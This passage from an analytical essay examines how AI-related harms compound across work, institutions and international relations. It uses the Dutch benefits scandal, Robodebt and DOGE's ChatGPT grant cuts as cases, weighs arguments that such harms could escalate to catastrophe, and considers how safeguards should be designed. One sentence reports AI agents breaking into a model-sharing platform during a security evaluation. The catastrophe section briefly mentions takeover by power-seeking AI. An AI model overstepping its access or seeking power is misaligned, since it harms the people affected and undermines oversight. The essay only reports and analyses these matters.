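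AI may have helped to justify the loss of expertise. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the promise of AI running large parts of the government discredited experienced civil servants and made a political transfer of power look like a technical change. The humanities case fits part of this argument, since the agency still had experts but DOGE overruled them. Documents obtained by ProPublica also show that DOGE officials proposed consolidating the VA's benefits claims department by relying more on AI. Staff losses and greater use of AI could then reinforce each other, but so far the proposal shows only that officials were considering such a consolidation.

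The evidence of harm to foreign partners is much weaker. ChatGPT classed a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs as DEI, even though American governments of both parties had condemned that persecution. Losing the study might leave American officials knowing less about China, but nobody has shown that it affected relations between the two states. One of the employees who cut the humanities grants also became president of the US Institute of Peace after DOGE took it over (Techdirt, *DOGE Bro’s Grant Review Process Was Literally Just Asking ChatGPT*), but that appointment was a political choice.

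The largest effects abroad came from cuts to foreign aid, though AI may have had little to do with them. Trump ordered a 90-day freeze on new development aid on the first day of his second term, and his administration later cancelled most programmes of USAID, the main American aid agency. Officials did not need software to impose a general freeze, and there is little public evidence that a language model chose which programmes to end. DOGE helped dismantle USAID, but its use of AI elsewhere does not mean that AI caused the cuts.

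### The three cases compared

Robodebt used a fixed rule for its central calculation, so it is delegation only in a looser sense than the other two cases. The DOGE column covers the humanities grants, for which there is a full court record.

| | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt | DOGE and the humanities grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision delegated | Which applications staff should check | Whether people had received too much, and how much | Whether a grant was connected with DEI |
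| Check removed or missing | Freedom to excuse honest mistakes | Staff investigation of each mismatch | Review by experts and a final decision by the chairman |
| Who noticed early | Officials at the social affairs ministry, in 2013 | Government lawyers, in 2014 | The acting chairman, in April 2025 |
| Time to correction | Six years from that warning to the court's change of course, with compensation still slow in 2024 | More than four years from launch to the end of the scheme, and nearly 11 to the second settlement | 13 months to the final ruling, after a temporary order in 2025 |
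| How far the harm spread | Tens of thousands of parents, their children, and the cabinet | About 433,000 people, and bereaved families | More than 1,400 grants, and the income of some scholars |
| What stopped it | The ombudsman, political pressure and a change in court rulings | Court cases and the government's admission that it had no legal basis | Lawsuits by scholars and their associations |

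All three cases had some form of human check, but somebody close to the decisions saw the problem and lacked the power to stop it. The acting chairman wrote to DOGE that cancelling a grant was "your decision", although he was legally in charge of the agency. Dutch staff could examine an application closely but had no way to excuse a mistake.

Officials also kept information from the institutions that were supposed to oversee them. The Dutch parliament received incomplete, inaccurate or late answers. In the humanities case, the government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which showed that DOGE had used ChatGPT. The government produced about 3,700 more after the judge ordered it to complete the record.

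*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) uses the term "unauditable authority" for cases where opaque AI, large numbers of decisions and barriers to information together overwhelm oversight. The three cases here are stronger evidence for the role of decision volume and information barriers than for the role of opaque AI. Anybody with the records could have repeated Robodebt's calculation by hand, and a single line of text was enough to show how DOGE had used ChatGPT. The difficulty was getting the records and dealing with thousands of decisions at once.

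Financial targets and deadlines discouraged caution. The Dutch office had to earn back its €25 million, Robodebt had to produce savings, and DOGE had a 30-day deadline. These pressures came from domestic politics. None of the three records gives rivalry with another state as the reason for weakening the checks, so they offer no evidence for that link.

None of the cases shows a complete loop through all three domains. In such a loop, a decision might put people out of work, the job losses might change how their government treated another state, and the resulting rivalry might push organisations to delegate more to AI. The humanities case affected people's work and the Dutch case affected national politics, but neither has a documented effect on relations between states. The Minab strike harmed people in another country, but nobody has traced its effects back to work in the United States.

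A complete loop may still be possible. Each inquiry or court examined one government's conduct and had little reason to look for effects abroad. A loop through several countries could take years to complete, and no single inquiry would have all the records needed to find it.

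## Could interacting harms end in catastrophe?

The harms in these cases ruined lives, but none threatened civilisation. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that harms of this kind could build up to an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest example, but a permanent dictatorship or a collapse from which civilisation never recovered would also count.

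Three recent arguments start from many smaller AI harms that make one another worse, and they disagree about the outcome. They differ from the older, best-known stories of AI catastrophe, in which one extremely capable system suddenly seizes power.

### Harms that weaken society's ability to respond

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes three claims: AI will cause several different harms, these harms will interact to do much more damage than they would separately, and the combined damage will cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. Bales does not say that this is likely, and compares the exercise to NASA working out how a space mission could fail.

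The argument assumes three things about the coming decades:

- Many people and institutions share power, so nobody can safely ignore the rest of the world.
- Change is fast, but people can still keep up with it, at least with the help of AI tools.
- AI agents become common, but none of them pursues a goal without limit.

These assumptions exclude a sudden takeover at the start, so the argument doesn't depend on one. Bales allows that the crisis could later make them false. The assumption about pace may be the least likely to hold. If change came too fast for people to keep up at all, the argument would no longer apply, though the danger might be greater.

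Bales lists seven kinds of harm: cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, lower wages or unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. AI seems likely to cause some of them, but many have a beneficial counterpart. For example, a model that finds weaknesses in software can help defenders as well as attackers. Bales leaves out the benefits to study the worst case, so the list can't show how likely the harms are to outweigh the benefits.

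The claim about interaction relies on one general mechanism, in which some harms weaken society's capacity to deal with others. The benefits agency that lost half its examiners is a small example. Bales describes four ways this could happen to a whole society, but each could also work in reverse and strengthen that capacity.

Bales draws on historical work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson to argue that inequality and unemployment could break the social contract. When inequality grows, more people compete for places in the elite, and those who fail can lead a discontented public against it. AI's clearest effect on work so far is on young people starting office careers, who might well become such leaders. But discontent can also produce reform, as it did with the New Deal.

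A series of emergencies could exhaust institutions. During the Covid pandemic, British hospitals at times had little capacity left for anything else. But emergencies can also increase capacity, as when scientists developed Covid vaccines in under a year. Bales accepts that AI might make governments more capable too.

Elites might fail to act because money protects them from some harms. If a cyberattack closes a public hospital, a rich person can go to a private one. Money gives much less protection against a pandemic or a stock market crash, so rich people have good reasons to prevent those.

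Disinformation could leave people unable to agree on what is going wrong, but AI can also correct false beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello and co-authors reported that conversations with a language model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

The harms could interact as Bales describes, but it is an open question how strong the effect would be and whether it would increase or reduce overall harm. Bales gives an example of a reduction, in which dramatic AI accidents lead to careful regulation that also reduces other harms.

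The claim about catastrophe has three possible routes:

1. A few people, companies or states gain extreme power through better access to AI, and use surveillance and automated armies to keep it.
2. Competition pushes organisations to hand most important decisions to AI systems. These systems serve narrow interests or pursue measurable targets such as economic output, and people can no longer change course.
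3. AI systems that seek power take over. They would need less ability to overcome a society already in crisis, and would risk less by trying.

The weakest part of the argument is that all three routes have to lead to something permanent. Past dictatorships have fallen through revolts, coups, lost wars and quarrels over succession. Automated armies might prevent revolts and coups, but rulers could still lose a war or quarrel over succession. Governments already pursue some measurable targets that serve people badly, and they sometimes change them when the results are bad enough. Bales calls all three routes speculative.

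The argument as a whole is also less likely to hold than any one of its steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 90% chance of several serious harms, a 50% chance that they would then compound strongly, and a 5% chance that the result would then be an existential catastrophe. The chance of all three is about 2%. Although that would be low for an ordinary forecast, it is alarming when the outcome is the end of civilisation, which is why Bales needs to show only that the danger is plausible. But the estimate depends heavily on the last probability, which has the least evidence behind it.

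### A slow build-up and a sudden trigger

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risk, where one abrupt event ends or permanently cripples civilisation, from accumulative risk. The accumulative argument has four premises:

1. Many AI systems cause disruptions that are serious but do not threaten civilisation.
2. The disruptions spread through economic, political and military systems and make one another worse.
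3. Society gradually loses its ability to recover from shocks.
4. An event that a healthier society would have survived then causes an irreversible collapse.

This is the pattern of stresses and triggers from polycrisis theory. Kasirzadeh illustrates it with a 2040 scenario called "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

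An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of fake media have destroyed public trust, which makes order harder to restore. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The scenario connects all three domains, but Kasirzadeh offers it as a thought experiment, not a forecast.

Few people dispute that AI systems can cause serious disruptions, but it is less certain that these disruptions spread, because many stay where they start. Robodebt harmed hundreds of thousands of people, yet there is no sign that it destabilised another country. Shocks can also make a society more resilient, as when regulators require banks to hold more capital after a financial crisis. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but assumes that the overall trend is towards greater fragility.

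One objection to the premise about collapse is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid showed. Covid does show that a shock can reach almost every country within weeks, but it is poor evidence that the damage would be irreversible, since most economies recovered.

Power cuts are usually reversible too. In April 2025 a blackout hit almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal, and operators restored power within about a day. An attack that destroyed large transformers would be much worse, because replacements can take more than a year to arrive. But even that would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors could never rebuild.

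Kasirzadeh also responds to the objection that so many interacting risks are impossible to track, arguing that this is a reason to build better monitoring. That is sensible, but the hypothesis remains hard to test because a supporter can interpret society's recovery from a shock as one of the partial recoveries on the way to collapse. A better test would measure whether recovery from similar shocks is getting slower.

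### A permanent loss of influence

The leverage argument about states is one part of a larger case by Kulveit and colleagues, which also covers the economy and culture. They call a social system "aligned" if it broadly gives people what they want. The table shows their six claims, each with an objection.

| Claim | Objection |
|---|---|
| Economies, cultures and states are fairly well aligned with people, but not automatically | Many states serve most of their people badly even now |
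| People keep them aligned through deliberate acts such as voting, and because the systems need human labour and thought | Slave owners needed their slaves' labour and still treated them brutally |
| If AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose influence of both kinds | Pensioners keep their influence by voting, and Norway stayed democratic despite its oil |
| AI will pursue harmful incentives more effectively than people do | Regulators, courts and campaigners can use AI as well |
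| When one system stops serving people, it makes the others worse | The same links can carry corrections |
| The likely result is permanent disempowerment, which is an existential catastrophe | People may notice and act while they still have power |

The example of slavery weakens the argument because it shows that a system can need people's labour without serving them. Laws, votes and organised movements must then be much of the reason that systems serve people, and these might outlast the need for labour. But slaves had few ways to withhold their work, whereas free workers could strike, so the example does not rule out that votes and laws are effective partly because workers can bargain.

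The argument that harms compound depends on how states, markets and culture influence one another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this influence serves harmful ends as readily as good ones, in answer to the objection that these systems keep one another in check. Their example is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes. They add that using a healthy system to restrain another can shift the burden onto the healthy one.

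Public opinion, science and the courts did eventually correct the tobacco industry, through the same kinds of link that it had exploited. In 1998 the main American companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to restrict their advertising. But the settlement came nearly 50 years after major studies had connected smoking with lung cancer, and by then smoking had killed millions of people.

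Kulveit and colleagues also think people could find it hard to notice their loss of influence and stop it, because they might become richer even as AI systems made more of the decisions and controlled more of the resources. The researchers call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

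People who did notice might still lose out by resisting. Companies and countries that kept humans in charge would, on this view, lose to those that didn't. The argument depends mainly on how large their disadvantage would be. If human control is only slightly less efficient, rich countries can accept the loss, as they do with safety rules and weekends. If it is a severe disadvantage in business and war, countries could keep it only by agreement, and the models of racing and restraint described earlier differ on how likely that is.

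### Three different catastrophes

Kasirzadeh describes a collapse of civilisation after a triggering event. Kulveit and colleagues describe a permanent loss of human influence, which needs no trigger and could happen while the economy grows. They think this loss could eventually lead to extinction. Bales includes a similar loss of control, as well as rule by a small group of people and a takeover by AI.

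These endings partly exclude one another. A collapse that destroyed power grids and chip factories would also shut down the AI systems expected to displace people. Rule by a small group requires a strong state, at least in the places it controls, but a collapse would leave states unable to function. The three arguments therefore don't simply add up to stronger evidence for a single danger.

The differences also affect how people would respond. They would have many obvious warnings of a collapse, such as blackouts and riots, but might have few of a gradual loss of influence, especially if living standards rose. A government that prepared for collapse by centralising power could make permanent rule by a small group more likely.

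### The missing backlash

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) accuses Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, of including only feedback that makes the risks worse. In their accounts, Jedlička argues, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People usually resist when technology disrupts their lives. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI.

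Jedlička thinks the two accounts neglect reinterpretation, mobilisation and conflict in particular. People reinterpret a technology when they change their minds about what it means and act on the new view. They mobilise when they organise with others who share that view, and conflict follows when others organise against them. How people react may depend more on whom they blame for job losses than on whether AI caused those losses.

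Expectations alone could change the course of AI. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden change in society caused by people expecting a technological breakthrough, whether or not the breakthrough comes. The market dip after Citrini's fictional memo may have been a very small example of expectations having an effect of their own.

The charge that the accounts contain only reinforcing feedback is too strong. Kasirzadeh mentions balancing feedback that could contain a crisis up to some threshold, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation and cultural resistance but doubt that they will be enough. Bales, whom Jedlička does not criticise, acknowledges balancing effects and sets them aside. A fairer criticism is that none of them estimates how strong these balancing effects would be, though Jedlička doesn't either.

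The three-domain example from earlier shows how much this omission could matter. When every link passed on 0.4 of the harm, the total was 15. Now suppose that one link changes sign. Tension between states had been pushing organisations to check AI less, but governments now respond to it by demanding more checks, so each unit of harm between states removes 0.4 units from organisations. If *w* is the harm in work, *o* in organisational decisions and *r* in relations between states, then:

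*w* = 1 + 0.4*o* + 0.4*r*

*o* = 1 + 0.4*w* − 0.4*r*

*r* = 1 + 0.4*w* + 0.4*o*

The first and third equations together imply that *w* and *r* are equal, so the last two terms of the second equation cancel and *o* = 1. Then *w* and *r* are both 1.4/0.6, or about 2.3, and the total is about 5.7.

| Link from states to organisations | Work | Organisational decisions | Relations between states | Total |
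|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 8.6 |
| −0.4 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| +0.4 at first, then −0.4 after two further rounds | 3.3 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 9.0 |

The total falls by more than 60%, although the other five links are as harmful as before. About two-thirds of that reduction comes from cutting the harmful link, so governments could gain most of the benefit without making rivalry beneficial. The harms still compound, since 5.7 is nearly twice the direct harm of 3. The last row shows how much harm a late reaction adds.

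### Is adoption slow enough?

Even weak balancing feedback can succeed if it has enough time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it will probably have enough. They distinguish progress in AI models from the development of useful products and from adoption by organisations, which is usually much slower. American factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric power because they had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and think that people's work will increasingly consist of supervising AI.

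Evidence from 2026 supports part of this argument. Total employment has changed little, although AI models have improved greatly. But some organisations have adopted AI quickly in the settings where Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution. DOGE carried out mass cancellations at the humanities agency three weeks after first meeting its leaders, and Hegseth told the American military to deploy new models within 30 days of their release. Adoption can be fast when the people in charge want speed and nobody can make them wait. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for ordinary businesses than for governments that believe they are in a race.

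### Resistance and delay in 2026

Opposition to data centres is already providing some balancing feedback. The proposal by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez to halt new data centres followed many local campaigns against them. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks such campaigns, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025, with delays making up most of that sum. In the forecast that Collins cites, data centres' power demand still more than doubles between 2025 and 2030, so opposition has so far affected where and when they are built more than their overall growth.

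Governments have also responded to accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* reports that the state sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. CBS News had reported in October that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law. These cases could make carelessness more expensive, but none has yet led to a judgment or a penalty.

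Some companies have slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the tests delayed the series only briefly.

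On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay. The company had put off pretraining its next model, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could filter out misuse more reliably. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay. If so, the company was responding to expected danger, as Jedlička's theory would predict.

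The delay will probably have little effect on the overall pace of AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or roughly 6% of the six weeks. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and its decision doesn't bind its competitors. The delay could matter more if other companies followed, or if Anthropic used the time to prevent a serious failure.

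In the worked example's terms, some links now have a minus sign, but most of the measured effects are small. The reactions are also uneven. Break-ins and data centres' heavy electricity use have provoked lawsuits and protests, while the loss of training for junior staff has met much less resistance.

### How a backlash can fail

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) thinks this unevenness is dangerous because governments attend to visible crises and neglect slow, structural ones. Each crisis takes money and experts that could have gone into prevention, so governments become less able to plan ahead and rely more on AI. In Sahoo's simulation, the decline in human capacity to govern becomes irreversible in 15 to 20 years. Common remedies, such as ways for people to challenge AI decisions, extend this to between 25 and 35 years but don't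 prevent it. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not evidence about real governments. But governments are known to neglect slow problems, and a backlash that comes only after a visible disaster may be too late.

AI companies can also steer the political response in their own favour. They lobbied for a single national standard before Trump's order against state AI laws. Such a standard could protect the public, but it could also shield companies from stricter state laws. Tobacco companies kept regulation weak for decades by similar means. Public anger therefore creates balancing feedback only if someone turns it into rules that reduce harm and then enforces them.

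A strong backlash could be destabilising. Jedlička accepts that conflict over AI might turn violent, or that governments might suppress it, entrenching the existing order for decades. Restraint in one country could also make a rival more reckless. In the race model with full information, a smaller lead leaves less room for caution. If enmity is 0.8 and a pause cuts the lead from 0.4 to 0.3, the leader's safety level falls from 0.50 to about 0.38 once racing resumes. A pause by both sides would avoid this problem.

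Jedlička also warns that societies that escaped earlier technological traps may have been lucky. So although the critique suggests that a smooth slide into catastrophe is less likely, it doesn't show that the alternatives are safe.

### What 272 experts expected

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts how likely and how severe they thought a range of AI risks were. They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own ratings. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds.

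The experts considered how 24 risks might play out over the following five years. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would carry on as before, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

If nothing changed, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% average chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The four highest averages were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for the concentration of power, and 16.6% for competitive races. With precautions, five risks remained above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

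This survey's definition of catastrophe includes events far smaller than those in the three arguments. An event qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses (about a thousandth of the world's yearly economic output), or very severe damage to something like democracy. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with much stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimated probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

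The survey also provides little evidence about compounding. The experts judged each risk separately, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it was that at least one catastrophe would occur. The separate figures aren't enough to calculate that likelihood. With 18 risks that each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% if they were independent, but 10% if they always occurred together. Neither calculation would show whether two risks together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

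The experts may also have been more worried than most. Some had volunteered, they rated only risks in their own areas, and they were not chosen for their forecasting record. Earlier research found that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled general forecasters do.

The comparison between the two scenarios is the closest the survey comes to measuring balancing feedback. With precautions, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 7% for competitive races. The experts therefore thought that human responses could roughly halve some of the largest risks. But Saeri and colleagues described the precautions only in general terms, so experts may have imagined different ones, and did not ask whether governments and companies were likely to take them.

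## Why protecting one domain at a time can fail

A safeguard is any rule, institution or practice that prevents, limits or repairs a harm. Governments usually design safeguards for one risk at a time. A labour ministry deals with lost jobs, a regulator with faulty decisions and a foreign ministry with rival states. If harms compound across domains, there is a case for designing the safeguards together.

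### The argument for joint design

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Safeguards rely on one another.
2. A cascade can disable several of them at once.
3. A measure that protects one domain can make another carry more risk. This is called burden-shifting.
4. People who design a safeguard for one domain should therefore take the other domains into account.

The first premise has good support. Robodebt's victims could appeal, and many won, but their victories didn't protect anyone else because there was no system for reporting the rulings to senior officials. The Dutch parliament could question ministers, but its oversight depended on getting accurate answers.

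The second premise matters because people tend to assume that safeguards fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a faulty decision must get past three checks and that each check misses 10% of faulty decisions. If the checks fail independently, one faulty decision in 1,000 gets through. If an outside event, such as a budget crisis, also disables all three checks 2% of the time, about 21 in 1,000 get through, even though each check still catches 90% of them the rest of the time.

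There is less evidence that a cascade involving AI would do this. In the Dutch case, officials, judges and parliament all failed the parents for years, but mainly because of a harsh law and political pressure, which were shared causes rather than a cascade. Kulveit and colleagues offer a more general reason to expect joint failure. Firms, governments and cultural institutions all have incentives to replace people with AI, so an institution may be losing human influence at the same time as the one it is supposed to restrain.

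The third premise is easiest to judge through particular policies.

### Redistribution that makes people dependent

If AI took over so much work that many people couldn't earn a living, a government could tax the income from AI and share it out. American politicians have already proposed versions of this. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, and spend the money on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Senator Bernie Sanders wants AI companies with at least $200 million in AI revenue to pay a special tax in shares. The aim is for the state to own half of the largest developers, according to Infostart's *AI- és robotadót szorgalmaznak* (2026).

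Such policies would reduce hardship, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that they could shift the burden onto the political system. If a family that pays $12,000 a year in tax emigrates, the government loses that money. But if the family has lost its work and lives on $40,000 a year from the state, the government saves money when the family leaves. The family has then lost its financial leverage over the government, which can now pressure the family by threatening to cut the payments.

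Public ownership adds a further risk, because a fund that owned half the AI industry would give a government the kind of control over profits that Andersen and Ross link to oil's harm to democracy. Norway, however, has stayed democratic with a large oil fund. Sanders intends the fund to give the public a direct say in how AI develops, and people would gain influence if it did.

Refusing to redistribute income would be a bad way to avoid this dependence, because people left with no income would be poor and have even less influence over their government. Pensioners, for example, depend on the state but remain politically powerful. The danger is greatest if an official can stop someone's payments at will. It is smaller if the law guarantees payments to everybody, or if the money pays for jobs, since workers can still strike.

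Redistribution can also worsen excessive automation in work itself. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's layoff model, a basic income may raise profits enough to attract new firms. Each firm then bears a smaller share of the lost sales its layoffs cause. In the earlier example, going from five firms to ten would widen the gap between actual automation and the joint optimum from 0.28 to 0.315. The two researchers still see a basic income as a useful addition to an automation tax.

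### A tax that sends automation abroad

In the same example, a tax of 0.28 of a wage on each automated task reduced automation from 63% of tasks to the joint optimum of 35%. If firms can avoid the tax by having a foreign subsidiary run the AI, at an extra cost of 0.10 per task, they will do so because it is cheaper than paying the tax, and each firm will automate 53% of its tasks. The tax still saves some jobs, but it raises no revenue to help the people who lose theirs.

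Protecting one domain can also strain relations between states. Several European countries taxed the local revenue of large internet companies, most of them American. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that refused to withdraw such taxes, and they expect similar pressure over taxes on AI. They suggest that countries act together, because a group would be harder to threaten.

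Fear of losing business already influences policy. According to Wrobel's *Finance Ministry eyes new taxes as AI threatens jobs and state revenues*, an interim report from Israel's Finance Ministry recommends against a dedicated AI tax because it could make the country less attractive to technology investors. The report instead proposes taxing capital gains, undeveloped land and imported digital services. Technology employees pay more than a third of Israel's income tax, so the state could lose substantial revenue if companies leave or replace their staff with AI. The report is evidence of officials' fears, but it doesn't establish that companies would leave.

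How easily a company can avoid an AI tax depends on what the government taxes. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) describes taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies or the employers that automate. A company can avoid a tax on its next data centre by building it elsewhere, but a tax based on where its customers are is harder to avoid because it can't move them.

Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, tested this difference for a country that imports its AI. When the share of computing done within the country fell from 100% to 20%, a levy on the AI revenue earned there still raised about 3.7% of national output. Wossnig acknowledges that this result follows from the definition of the tax, which is also why such a tax is hard to escape. However, output fell to about 78% of its untaxed level because AI companies responded by supplying less. The levy also would not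 stop another government from threatening tariffs.

A country can sometimes act alone. South Korea reduced a tax break for companies that invest in automation, and this change is often called the first robot tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research suggesting that the change may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs. A company has less reason to leave a country that cuts a subsidy than one that imposes a new charge exceeding the cost of moving.

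### Human review without trained reviewers

Requiring humans to review automated decisions protects people from bad ones only if the reviewers can recognise a bad decision. If nobody trains replacements for reviewers who retire, fewer and fewer people must check a growing number of decisions, yet every organisation can still report that a human checked every case.

The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that the Act doesn't specify how those people stay competent once AI does the routine work. Their model shows why an organisation might let its staff's checking skills fade even if it had to pay for all the harm its errors caused. While an automated checker works well, an extra hour of human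 practice catches few additional errors, so it no longer seems worth the cost.

In one simulation, an organisation with a basic checker caught 86.8% of errors while the checker worked and 75.0% when it first failed. An organisation with a much better checker caught 99.3% while it worked but only 21.5% when it first failed, because its staff had stopped practising. Retraining began at once, and after ten periods the second organisation was only about 6 percentage points behind. Over the long run, it missed 8.8% of errors, against 15.0% for the first. Letting skills fade can therefore be reasonable where a temporary failure does little damage, but dangerous where a few missed errors could start a war or close a hospital.

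These figures are simulated, but there is some evidence that real skills fade. After several clinics introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies, doctors' detection rate in procedures without the AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' effort could explain part of the fall.

The supply of new reviewers could also shrink as AI takes over the routine work that beginners learn from, a problem that *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls the "Missing Junior Loop". *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) adds that a smaller pool of experts would make each check more expensive, even in fields where checking works well today. Keeping the number of junior jobs steady might not be enough. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) models an economy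 in which automation doesn't reduce entry-level employment but still slows growth because fewer beginners work alongside the best experts.

The shortage is still a forecast. Besides interest rates, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists earlier overhiring and tax changes as possible reasons for the gap between junior and senior employment in software. *Will AI Replace Juniors* (2026) describes another possibility, in which junior jobs survive but require skills that employers once expected only of senior staff. Beginners in such jobs might learn to check AI sooner, if they could acquire those skills before being hired.

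### Comparing measures in the three-domain example

In the three-domain example, we can compare measures that reduce a harm where it starts with measures that weaken the links between domains. As before, *a* is the fraction of its harm that each domain passes to each of the others, and the numbers are only illustrative.

| Measure | Total with strong links (*a* = 0.4) | Total with weak links (*a* = 0.1) |
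|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 3.75 |
| Halve the direct harm in work | 12.5 | 3.13 |
| Do the same, but raise the link from work to organisations by 0.1 | 14.8 | 3.22 |
| Halve one link | 11.1 | 3.67 |
| Cut both links between work and organisations | 6.8 | 3.47 |
| Halve the direct harm in all three domains | 7.5 | 1.88 |
| Halve every link | 5.0 | 3.33 |

Halving the direct harm in work does more good than halving all six links when the links are weak, and the two are equally good when *a* is 1/7, or about 0.14. When the links are strong, halving just one of them does more good than halving the direct harm in work.

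That comparison slightly understates the value of single-domain protection, since a government could protect each domain separately. Halving all three direct harms works better than halving every link unless *a* is above 1/3. Three separate policies can therefore work well even when a fair amount of harm spreads between domains.

The third row of the table represents burden-shifting. With strong links, a measure that halves the direct harm in work saves 2.5 units, but a side effect that raises one link from 0.4 to 0.5 cancels more than 90% of the saving. With weak links, a side effect of the same size cancels only about 15%. The same policy could therefore be almost useless in a tightly connected society, even if its side effect would be tolerable in a loosely connected one.

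So the case for joint design depends on how strong the links are, which nobody has measured. It also depends on how much money and time each measure would take, which the table leaves out. Halving the harm from layoffs might take one well-funded programme, while halving the strength of the links between rival states and their armies' decisions might take years of diplomacy.

### The case for one rule per risk

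Rules that address a single risk have practical advantages that could easily be lost if rules were designed for several risks together. Inspectors can check compliance, legislators can pass the rules without first agreeing on how society works, and the public knows whom to blame when they fail.

In the United States, for example, nuclear reactor operators keep an active licence only if they work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, according to Gan and Gan. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return. An inspector can check this from the work records. By contrast, America's aviation regulator only encouraged airlines to let pilots practise flying by hand, and a government auditor later found that the regulator couldn't tell how often pilots did so.

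The institutional cases also support simple rules. A ban on raising debts from averaged income alone would have prevented most of Robodebt's harm, and a hardship clause would have spared many Dutch families. Officials could have adopted either rule without considering the labour market or foreign policy. Split responsibility made the Dutch scandal worse, and designing protections jointly would involve even more ministries, each of which could wait for the others to act.

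Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas defend a dedicated automation tax by citing the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen's principle that each market failure needs its own policy instrument. The principle is a good reason not to expect one policy to solve everything. But Tinbergen also recognised that one instrument can affect several goals, so a government may need separate instruments and still have to decide their levels together.

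### Lindblom and Perrow

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic defence of step-by-step policy in a 1959 article, *The Science of "Muddling Through"*. He argued that officials facing a complex problem can't list every goal and work out every consequence. They do better to compare a few options that differ slightly from existing policy, try one, and correct it when they see the results. People who disagree about goals can often agree on the next step. If one agency overlooks an interest, another agency or a pressure group will usually defend it.

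Any plan that needs a complete map of the links between work, organisations and states faces a serious objection, because officials could spend years on the map and still get the important links wrong. A small mistake in an ordinary rule, by contrast, is easy to reverse.

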